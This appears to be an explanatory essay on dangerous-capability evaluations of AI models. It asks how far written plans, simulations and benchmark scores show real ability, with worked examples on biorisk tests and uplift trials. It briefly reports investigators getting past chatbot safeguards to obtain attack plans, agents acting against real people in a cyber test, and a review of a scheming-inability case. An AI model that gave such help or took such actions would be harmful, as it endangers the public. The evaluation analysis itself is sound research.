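# Whether a model that describes or rehearses a procedure can carry it out

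## What a test output is and what it is evidence of

A dangerous-capability test is an experiment to find out whether an AI model could cause serious harm or help a person cause it. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text and produces text in reply. The harms are mostly attacks on computer systems and the making of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators won't let a model make a pathogen to find out whether it can, so they use safer substitutes, such as a written plan or a rehearsal on a practice network. They then have to judge how much they can infer from this output about the model's ability to carry out the real procedure.

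Developers run these tests partly because they have promised to. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the commitments. OpenAI tracks whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, Anthropic tracks whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of the types just named, and Google tracks whether its models help with high-impact cyber attacks. Developers publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards. In-house testing also lets a company find weaknesses during training and change its safeguards before release, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

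Governments also test models, since much of the evidence otherwise comes from the companies that sell them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates agents, which are language models that software connects to tools and runs in a loop so that they can act. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests, and it paused the riskiest tests. AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing can resume. In the United States, the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework on 3 August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had published neither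 the document nor the metrics at that point.

### Four kinds of output

Take a harmless task: moving a small shop's website from one rented server to another.

An evaluator can ask for a **written procedure**, a step-by-step description with nothing carried out. Asked how to move a website to a new machine, for example, the model answers with a numbered list: copy the files, export the database of products and orders, load it on the new machine, adjust the settings, test, then change the public address record so that visitors arrive at the new machine. A grader marks the list against a checklist. The model has not moved the website, and many tutorials contain most of what a good list needs.

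In a **simulated run**, the model issues commands one at a time and gets a response to each from a substitute for the real servers. The substitute can be another language model playing the server, a program with fixed rules, or a replica. For hacking tests, the replica is a cyber range, a working copy of a computer network built for practice attacks. The model now has to respond to events, but only those the simulation contains. Suppose the new server has a newer version of the database software, which rejects the old export file. A faithful replica would also reject the file, but a language model improvising the server's replies may well report a successful import, because imports in tutorials usually succeed.

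In a **partial demonstration**, the model performs the real task but completes only part of it or needs help to finish. For example, it might copy the files and load the database on the actual new server, then leave the rest to a technician. Or it might do every step, with a technician stepping in twice when it gets stuck. Evaluators often divide a long task into milestones, intermediate states that the task must pass through, and test each one separately. Because the steps are real, this reveals problems within them that nobody anticipated, such as a rejected export file, but it may miss problems that arise between one step and the next.

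**Full execution** means that the model completes the whole move and the result confirms that it worked. With the old server switched off, customers can reach the site and a test order is saved in the database. The confirmation matters because moves like this often fail late. For example, if a forgotten script on the old server emailed the invoices every night, nobody notices that they have stopped until the next morning.

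When a task is dangerous, evaluators often test a model on a harmless stand-in that needs the same skills. Completing the whole stand-in is strong evidence that the model can do that task, but applying the result to the dangerous task also requires an argument that the two are similar enough.

Public discussion tends to blur these differences, as a recent American case shows. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots and put together written plans for attacks. After consulting experts, GAO judged the plans largely viable. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* quotes GAO's conclusion that grave harm could have followed if its staff had been malicious and "carried out the plans". MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms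 Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* adds GAO's caveat that an attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the chatbots supplied. Because GAO tested written procedures and relied on expert opinion to judge whether they would work, its findings are a good reason to worry about the safeguards but much weaker evidence that the attacks would have succeeded.

### The model alone, or a person with the model

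"The model can move a website" can mean that the model does the job on its own, as an agent with access to both servers, or that the site's owner, who has never logged in to a server, can do it with the model's advice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, covers both meanings. It defines the aim of dangerous-capability tests as finding out what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases itself, to accomplish.

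Either claim can be true without the other. The owner can telephone the hosting company and read the password off a note in a drawer, which an agent without a telephone cannot do. But the owner might also paste a command into the wrong window or give up late at night, and the agent won't. Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that even if a model cannot create malware, inexperienced programmers might be able to create it using the model. They leave the relation between the two claims, which needs separate treatment, to another paper.

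What someone can do with a model's plan depends heavily on what they already have. CSIS pictures each actor with a partly built ladder of expertise, money, materials and access, to which the model adds some of the missing rungs. If a plan leaves out the invoice script, an experienced administrator will add it without comment, but a novice will follow the plan as written. The GAO investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience as well as on the chatbots, so their plans are evidence of what trained investigators can do with a chatbot. They are only indirect evidence of what a novice, or a model acting alone, could do.

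Evaluators call the improvement that a model brings to people's performance uplift: how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The word leans towards one answer, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. To measure it, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. They define an uplift ratio and a synergy ratio,

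U = HAI / H and S = HAI / max(H, AI),

where H is the performance of people alone, AI that of the model alone and HAI that of people with the model.

Suppose 20 of 100 shop owners move their site unaided, 50 of 100 manage it with the model, and the model alone succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts. Then U is 2.5 and S is about 0.83. The model helped the owners a lot, but their involvement lowered its success rate. Without the model-alone condition, an evaluator would have missed that drop and might have concluded that keeping the model away from novices deals with most of the risk.

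The ratio U doesn't show how high the success rates are. An increase from 1 success in 100 to 5 gives the same U as an increase from 20 to 100. When nobody succeeds unaided, a single assisted success makes U infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a novel capability. A report therefore has to give the underlying rates alongside the ratio.

Much current testing includes neither comparison. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this testing usually stops as soon as the harmful text appears. The testers therefore don't learn whether a user could have put the text to use.

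### What it means to have a capability

*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945) gives the classic argument for distinguishing the ability to describe a procedure from the ability to carry it out. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The pupil memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concludes that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case, and that people show they know how to do something by doing it. One of his examples is the experimenter, whose skill lies in the experiments he carries out and not in the maxims he can recite.

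Conversely, someone who cannot state the rules may still be able to follow them. Ryle's sharp pupil, for example, argues well without having heard of formal logic.

Philosophers have not settled whether knowing how to do something is itself knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives Ryle's view, that it is not, as the majority opinion. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) dates the contemporary dispute to 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended intellectualism, the view that it is. Who is right may not matter much for testing. In Ryle's own text, the intellectualist replies that the bad player never really knew the maxims and merely had them by heart. An evaluator reading a flawless procedure cannot tell from the text alone whether the model knows it or merely has it by heart.

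Ryle was writing about people. Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional account for models, on which a model has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they are not claiming that models have an inner life. An output counts as an attempt at X when aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. Evaluators can check this by altering the input, since the output should change when the task changes but not when only the wording does. For example, a model told to answer 57 to every question will give the correct sum for 23 plus 34, but it will also answer 57 when asked for 24 plus 34, which shows that it was not adding.

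The same check works on the plan for the shop's website. A plan that responds to the task has to change if the model is told that the new server runs a different operating system, but its steps should stay the same if only the shop's name changes. A model is reciting if it produces the same tutorial for the original request and both variations.

On this account, a single success does not show that a model has an ability, because a program that emitted words at random would eventually produce a perfect plan. Evaluators therefore need many versions of the task. They also need more than one set-up, because Harding and Sharadin count a model as able if it reliably succeeds when it tries under *some* set of background conditions, and as unable only if there is no such set. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the scaffold, meaning the software, tools and prompts that turn a model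 into an agent. Evaluators call the search for a model's best performance elicitation. Nobody can search every set-up, so a model that fails might still succeed in one that evaluators haven't tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the same definition and also concludes that a failed performance does not necessarily mean the model lacks the competence.

Evaluators must also set aside outputs that were not attempts, such as refusals, before they count successes. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model on human preferences mostly makes it attempt harmful things less often and barely changes how often its attempts succeed. If they are right, a refusal is evidence about the model's behaviour but hardly any evidence about its capability. Their account runs into trouble if training works so well that no prompt can draw out an attempt. Most people would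 then say the model had lost the ability, though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They acknowledge the problem and point to a possible amendment from the philosophy of action. The case is unlikely in practice, because a little further training undoes this kind of restraint.

The account does not specify how often a system must succeed to count as succeeding reliably. For some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern, as Harding and Sharadin note, while a shop would want its migration to work nearly every time. A usable claim about capability therefore has to state how often a system would succeed, and under what conditions, if someone set it to do the task. An average checklist score is not a success rate, because a plan with eight of ten steps right earns 80% and may leave the shop offline. For a similar reason, *Position* (2025), a paper on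 theories of capability, recommends that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean, since average performance and mastery of particular skills are not directly comparable.

Evaluators may also be testing the wrong thing. Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One could test him by giving him vases to judge, or by asking him to list the features that distinguish the genuine ones. Each test turns the capability into something measurable, and Harding and Sharadin call the difference between what a test measures and what people care about an operationalisation gap. Grading a model's plans is a sound test of whether it can write plans, but there is a gap when someone uses the grade to judge whether the model can carry them out.

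### Where writing is doing

For some tasks there is no such gap. If the task is to translate a contract or write a program that sorts a list, the text is the product, so the grader only needs to read the translation or run the program. Whether there is a gap depends largely on how the task is described, though. Producing propaganda requires only writing it, but gaining political influence also requires an audience, which, as CSIS observes, the model does not supply.

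On a computer, the same line of text can be advice or action, depending on where it goes. A command to copy the shop's files is only a suggestion in a chat window, but entering it in a terminal, which runs typed commands, copies the files. This is a large part of why CSIS treats hacking differently from biology or nuclear weapons. Entire hacking operations take place online, and models can work directly on code, terminals and networks.

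Writing a plan differs from carrying it out because the writer commits to step nine without having seen the result of step three. An agent that gets an error message at step three has to deal with it, for example when a database rejects its export file, a problem the plan didn't cover. Reliability over many steps is also a known weak point of AI systems. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, lists it together with tasks that involve the physical world.

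The gap grows as more of the task lies outside the text. In the website move, little does, perhaps a password and some undocumented history. Laboratory work also requires materials, equipment, waiting, and tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions convey badly or not at all. CSIS's example of uranium enrichment is an extreme case. A model may explain the process, but even a better explanation would not supply centrifuges or fissile material.

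Cheap tests may still predict a good deal. *PACE* (2026) observes that SWE-Bench, a set of software tasks for agents, draws on abilities (planning, writing code, checking the result) that cheaper tests without agents already measure. Those tests should therefore, in principle, predict success as an agent. This is quite plausible for software, because the tasks require little else. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews three studies of agents and finds that none tested whether success at programming carries over to dangerous work such as weapons engineering. It rates that step as plausible but unvalidated.

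Test scores can also lead readers to underestimate a model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a strong score on a reasoning task does not establish reliable execution, but that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them. With such a workflow, a model with middling scores on every separate test could still move the website.

### How far one result should move an estimate

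Bayes' rule gives a way to state how much a test result is worth. In the form that *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) sets out, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a passed test,

odds after = odds before × P(pass if capable) / P(pass if incapable).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model can do some dangerous task from start to finish. On a written test, 95% of capable models pass, but so do 60% of incapable ones, because the material is in textbooks. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so a pass raises the estimate from 20% to 28%. On an end-to-end test that uses a realistic stand-in for the task, 70% of capable models pass, since a long task offers many chances for error, and 5% of incapable ones do. That likelihood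 ratio is 14, so a pass raises the estimate from 20% to 78%.

Counting models gives the same answers and is easier to follow. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are capable and 800 are not.

| Result | Capable models | Incapable models | Chance that a model with this result is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the written test | 190 | 480 | 28% |
| Fails the written test | 10 | 320 | 3% |
| Passes the end-to-end test | 140 | 40 | 78% |
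| Fails the end-to-end test | 60 | 760 | 7% |

Failing the written test lowers the estimate to 3%, while failing the end-to-end test lowers it only to 7%. Easy tests are therefore better for ruling a capability out, and hard tests are better for ruling it in. The 3% estimate depends on capable models almost never failing the written test. It would not hold if they refused to answer or if, like Ryle's pupil who reasons well but cannot state the rules, they could carry out a procedure without being able to describe it.

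Adding more written tests does not solve the problem. If the 480 incapable models that passed the first test did so because they had learned the textbook material, they will pass later written tests too, and the estimate will stay near 28% however many passes the evaluator collects. Multiplying the ratios together would be a mistake because it treats the tests as independent.

Real evaluations seldom come with numbers like these. External reviewers tried the method on the evidence for Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme against their overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains that they published no point estimates because the likelihoods were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and carried over to deployment.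 The reviewers still found the exercise useful because it made them examine the evidence in a structured way, which seems about as much as one should expect from it.

The figures also change as models improve. Suppose better training raises the share of incapable models that pass the written test from 60% to 90%, while everything else stays the same. A pass now raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%. A failure lowers it to 11%, instead of 3% as before, because far fewer incapable models now fail.

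## Written step-by-step procedures and how they are scored

In the worked example above, 60% of incapable models passed the written test. For a real test, that share depends on the questions, the marking method and the passing score.

### From a question to a score

The model may have to pick a single fact from a list or write a complete laboratory plan. Someone who knows the field writes an answer key for closed questions and a rubric for open ones, listing what a good answer contains and how many points each item is worth. A grader, either a person or another model, scores each answer against the key or rubric. The evaluator then compares the total with a pass mark.

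SecureBio, an organisation that writes many of the biological tests, has a test called World Class Biology, with 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Its rubrics list what an answer must and must not contain, so a serious error can fail an otherwise good answer. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a looser method, in which experts develop a whole attack scenario with the model, then rate the model's help from 0 to 4 and the scenario's feasibility from 0 to 3.

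Graders can disagree about the same model. Two of the chemistry experts on that panel rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. In 2025, outside experts marked answers to 33 questions about biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of them, one fewer than its predecessors and below the pass mark of 27. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had done the marking. Automatic grading can also be unreliable. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring on a test in which models design DNA fragments may pass designs that would not work and exclude some valid approaches, and it intends to drop the test.

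The evaluator also has to decide how many attempts count. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but taking the best of 30 attempts per question raised the score to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because a malicious user could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. For its long virology tasks, though, it scored the best of five attempts. Scoring the best attempt is a cautious way to rule out a capability, but a lenient way to show that a model has it.

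Pass marks can be fairly arbitrary. OpenAI admitted this about an early study of biological risk, which treated an expert score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern. Tests of safeguards usually score whether the model complied, so an answer can count as harmful even if it is incorrect.

### What a rubric can check

A grader can check whether a procedure is plausible, correct, complete, or sufficient for someone to act on. One example is a procedure for making yoghurt. The cook heats a litre of milk to about 85°C, stirring so that it doesn't burn, and lets it cool to about 43°C. The cook then stirs in a few spoonfuls of live yoghurt, keeps the jar warm for six to eight hours, and puts it in the fridge.

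A yoghurt recipe is plausible if it reads like one, and a grader who has never made yoghurt can judge that. It is correct if its statements are true, which takes some knowledge to check. Completeness is harder to check because the grader has to notice what is missing. Whether the recipe is sufficient depends on the reader as well as the text. "Keep the jar warm" is enough for someone who makes yoghurt every week, but a beginner may put the jar on a radiator and overheat the yoghurt.

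A rubric for making yoghurt might give one point each for the quantity of milk, heating it, the right temperature, stirring, cooling, using live yoghurt, the amount of yoghurt, keeping the jar warm, the number of hours, and putting it in the fridge.

| Recipe | Points out of 10 | What the cook gets |
|---|---|---|
| Has everything | 10 | Yoghurt |
| Omits the quantity of milk, the stirring and the fridge | 7 | Yoghurt, perhaps slightly burnt |
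| Omits the cooling | 9 | Warm milk, because the heat kills the bacteria |
| Calls for yoghurt without specifying that it must be live | 9 | Warm milk, if the shop's yoghurt was heat-treated |

The recipe with the lowest score works, while two recipes with nine points can fail, because the rubric scores each step independently even though the steps depend on each other. An evaluator can allow for this by counting fatal errors separately, or by giving credit only if every part is right, as Anthropic did for its long virology tasks. Both methods depend on the rubric's writer knowing which errors are fatal. A rubric can also penalise a recipe that works. Some cultures set at room temperature, so a sound recipe using one would lose points for not keeping the jar warm.

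Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found errors of this kind in its plans for weapons, including quantities off by a factor of ten and yield figures that turned out to be guesses. According to Anthropic, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. The feasibility scale in that system card only partly accounts for this difference between users. Its top rating is for a plan that a motivated *expert* could execute without significant changes, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do with the plan.

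### What different formats test

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, covers the biological tests of eight AI companies. The most common type was the benchmark, a fixed set of closed questions that a program can mark. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They are easy to repeat, and outsiders can compare the results across companies.

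In the simplest benchmarks, the model picks one answer from a list. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. The options supply the content, so the model only has to recognise a step that it might never have included in its own plan. In the stricter multiple-response format, the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. With five statements there are 32 possible combinations, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

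Short-answer questions remove the list, so the model has to produce the answer, but this doesn't always make them harder. Ho and Berg point out that models scored lower on the multiple-response version of one virology test than on the open-ended version. This may be because a model can earn the marks for an open-ended answer without having to judge every wrong statement.

A troubleshooting question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the cause or the remedy. It tests knowledge of what failure looks like, which a recipe usually leaves out. But the question also makes the diagnosis easier by including relevant details. If someone writes that their yoghurt is still liquid after eight hours and that they stirred in the culture straight after the milk boiled, the cause is easy to identify, but a beginner might not have mentioned the boiling.

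Long-form tests require a whole plan, so they are the only tests here that directly measure completeness. Anthropic's two long virology tasks ask a model to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen, but nobody carries out what it writes. Scores below 0.5 counted towards ruling out a dangerous level of capability, and scores above 0.8 towards ruling it in. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 0.802 and 0.872, according to its system card. Mythos 5.1 scored about the same in September, at 0.81 and 0.87. Most of the improvement up to Opus 4 came from the part of the tasks in which the model designs genetic sequences, which it can do entirely on a computer.

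### The Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is meant to test what virologists learn from laboratory work and could not have learned from a textbook. SecureBio built it with the Center for AI Safety and 57 virologists. It has 322 questions, many with images, on topics such as growing viruses in cell cultures and working out why an experiment failed. It leaves out general molecular biology and the most hazardous material.

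SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the question writers had at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio checked whether non-experts could find the answer by searching the web. Many questions came from niche problems the writers had run into in their own experiments, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

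Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. A score that low raises doubt about whether the answer key is always right. Ho and Berg remark that the problems are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. Much of the difficulty presumably also comes from the format, since one wrong tick means no credit for the question.

Models had passed the expert average by spring 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5, higher than any of the experts who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for that model without OpenAI's Codex software. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5, using an updated version of the test software. The old version had given 56% for Mythos 5 and 59% for Opus 5.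 Anthropic rightly does not consider such differences meaningful.

Anthropic still uses the expert average of 22.1% as its threshold for notable performance. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded it by early 2025, so passing it no longer helps to distinguish recent models. These models still get about four in ten questions wrong, and someone who needs a model's help would struggle to tell which answers are wrong.

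LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broader set of multiple-choice questions meant to test whether a model could be a useful assistant in biological research. Anthropic's 2025 tests include four of its parts, on reading figures, understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning how to copy genes. For the protocol questions, the designers put errors into published protocols and asked models to find them. This is an efficient way to write questions with known answers, but it is unclear how closely the planted errors resemble the ones people make. Ho and Berg add that a malicious user could look up the correct protocol anyway.

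o3 scored 78% on the protocol questions and human experts scored 79%, according to AI Frontiers. Claude Opus 4, run without search or bioinformatics tools, matched or exceeded the human baseline on three of the four parts but fell well short of it on questions about figures. These 2025 results are the latest found. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not include LAB-Bench among their biological tests.

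Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative than LAB-Bench because its questions target practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses. This seems right, though both only test answers. A model's correct answer about the likely cause of a failed cell culture doesn't show whether its remedy would have worked in the next one.

### Anthropic's plan-writing trial

A benchmark also leaves out the person who would use the model. Anthropic tried to include that person in a 2025 trial in which people wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

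Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. Two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with research tools and its safeguards removed. Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
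| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The ratio is the uplift ratio U from the previous section, calculated from rubric scores instead of success rates. Anthropic decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. It judged the ratio of 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out a dangerous level of help, and released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

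The control group's scores make Anthropic's caution understandable. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio of 2.9. Three points is a small difference for a group of at most ten people whose average had a margin of 13 points. The upper threshold is also odd. Ho and Berg observe that five times 25% is 125%, so no group could have reached it if the rubric stopped at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the rubric or the range of possible scores.

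Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those of the people who had Opus 4. Anthropic's later *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. A 2023 experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference between plans written with a language model and plans written with the internet alone, so the 2025 result suggests that the newer models were more useful for planning.

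The pattern of better scores and persistent failures seems to have continued. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records a virology trial in which the control group averaged 0.27 and the best assisted group 0.68. People using Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures each, down from 6.6 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. These figures don't measure how hard the failures would be to fix. Some might stop a beginner for good, while others might be discovered on the first attempt and delay the work by a week.

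Nobody made that first attempt. Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real situations and says they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials, and the actor's persistence. Two days is also a short time, and a person with months could find and correct mistakes that a participant left in the plan, or could lose interest.

### What a high score can justify

An obvious objection to all these tests is that they are too easy to justify drastic decisions. Suppose a company's model answers hard biology questions as well as doctoral students who can look things up. Acting on that result might mean withholding the model or pausing development, which would do serious harm to the company and to people with legitimate uses for the model. The company can reply that answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. Evaluators then write a harder test, perhaps on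 troubleshooting, and the model eventually passes that too. The objection then becomes that a beginner would not know what to ask, or would lack the manual skill to follow the advice.

A model that fails a test is probably safe, but when one passes, people keep asking for a harder test. If models improve quickly, one may pass every available test before anyone has agreed which result would justify expensive measures. This argument implies that people should agree in advance on a test demanding enough that a pass would justify those measures, and work backwards from it. The natural candidate is a trial in which beginners try to make a harmless virus in a real laboratory.

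Ho and Berg largely share this view of what passing a test is worth. They think the existing tests are not strong evidence that models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They found that the tests barely address hands-on skill and access to laboratories, the two things sceptics care about most, and that companies disclose too little about their unpublished tests for anyone else to interpret them. Yet they think Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the same tests could no longer rule out the danger. Weak evidence may justify a reversible precaution even if it doesn't establish that amateurs can now make weapons.

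*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and opposes mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigour. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it distinguishes between test-takers. They found that many tasks no longer separate strong models from weak ones. However, recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers expect to be relevant to real risks, so not all progress on these benchmarks can be dismissed as better recall of textbooks.

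*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is also mainly about the gap between a benchmark score and an estimate of risk. It reviews hundreds of papers on tests, human trials and safeguards. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, released it as a preprint, before peer review. He tried to check it with a team of Claude agents, but nearly every model he used refused at some point because of the subject, so he checked it by rereading instead.

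Defenders of written tests can fairly reply that practising virologists work out why experiments fail, so a model that correctly diagnoses an unpublished case has done part of the job rather than merely described it. For this reason, AI Frontiers treats the VCT as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability. Ho and Berg have doubts, but they also accept that not all tacit knowledge is manual skill, and that people who regard such knowledge as an obstacle should take high scores on these questions seriously.

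An expert wrote each VCT question, chose the image and decided which details of the experiment to mention. A beginner at the bench would have to notice the problem and decide what to show and tell the model before it could help, and would then have to carry out the remedy. The model's diagnosis is real skill, but it relies on information that an expert selected. A beginner can send a photograph and answer the model's questions, which may recover part of what the expert put into the question, but a one-shot written test can't measure how much.

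Benchmarks are also cheaper than laboratory trials. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, against millions for a trial large enough to detect an effect. The benchmark can then be run on every new model for a fraction of that price. After judging that Opus 5 did not exceed the capabilities of Mythos 5, Anthropic skipped human trials and relied on automated tests. SecureBio accepts that such tests may only weakly reflect what happens in a laboratory, and defends them mainly as cheap, repeatable evidence that can help to rule a capability out. Even for that use, wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than raising a false alarm.

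## Experiments in which one model explains a task and then performs it

When a task is harmless, researchers can go beyond written tests, which end before anyone acts on the answer. They can ask a model to explain how to do the task, have the same model do it, and count how often a correct explanation comes with a correct performance. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, using games, poems, puzzles and sums. Most of them found a gap between explanation and performance. The gap has several causes, some much easier to remove than others.

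### Working out the best choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Gemma2 27B play a game with coloured buttons. Gemma2 is an open model from Google, and the number gives its size in billions of parameters. Each button pays a random reward that varies around its own hidden average, and the player has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. It is tempting to keep pressing the best button so far, but an untried one may pay more. A standard rule for this problem, known as upper confidence bound, is to calculate a value for every button and press the one with the highest:

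value = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It is infinite for a button with no presses, so anyone who follows the rule tries every button before repeating one.

The researchers told the model to write down the rule, calculate the values and act on them. In the round they print, the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and the other buttons never. The correct values are:

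| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 |
| Any other | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The model miscalculated the values of blue (as 1.17) and green (as 1.47) but ranked them correctly. It also wrote that the other buttons had infinite values and were therefore a high priority, but then it pressed green, explaining that green's value was high enough to justify another try.

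Schmied and colleagues found that 89% of the model's written reasoning over 64 games was correct (87% in the paper's main text). They counted reasoning as correct if the model gave the highest value to the right button, even when its calculations were slightly wrong. In rounds with correct reasoning, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of those rounds, it made what they call a greedy choice, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried.

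Many of these greedy choices are probably repeats of one mistake. Once a player has tried every button, the best button it has tried is the best overall, and the researchers count pressing it as correct. Greedy errors can therefore occur only while some buttons remain untried. A model that stops exploring after round 12 can make the same error in each of the remaining 38 rounds. When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the rule. Much of the gap therefore comes from the model's tendency to leave buttons untried.

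Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and both played better. The 2B model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and an extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. At noughts and crosses, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. The researchers conclude that the training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. This is plausible, but they measured that gap directly only in the untrained 27B model, so their evidence that it narrowed in the smaller models is the improved play.

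### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap on tasks that, unlike the button game, need neither arithmetic nor a long memory. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, and it recognised this when asked.

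In one experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% when editing one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether an example fitted the concept, which was reported as a score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is the 50% error rate of guessing.

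Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to explain why exams designed for people may not work for models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can expose a misunderstanding. For example, a person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. If a model can define a haiku perfectly and still write an incorrect one, its definition is much weaker evidence of understanding than a student's would be. The same problem affects a virology question that experts chose because only someone with laboratory experience could answer it.

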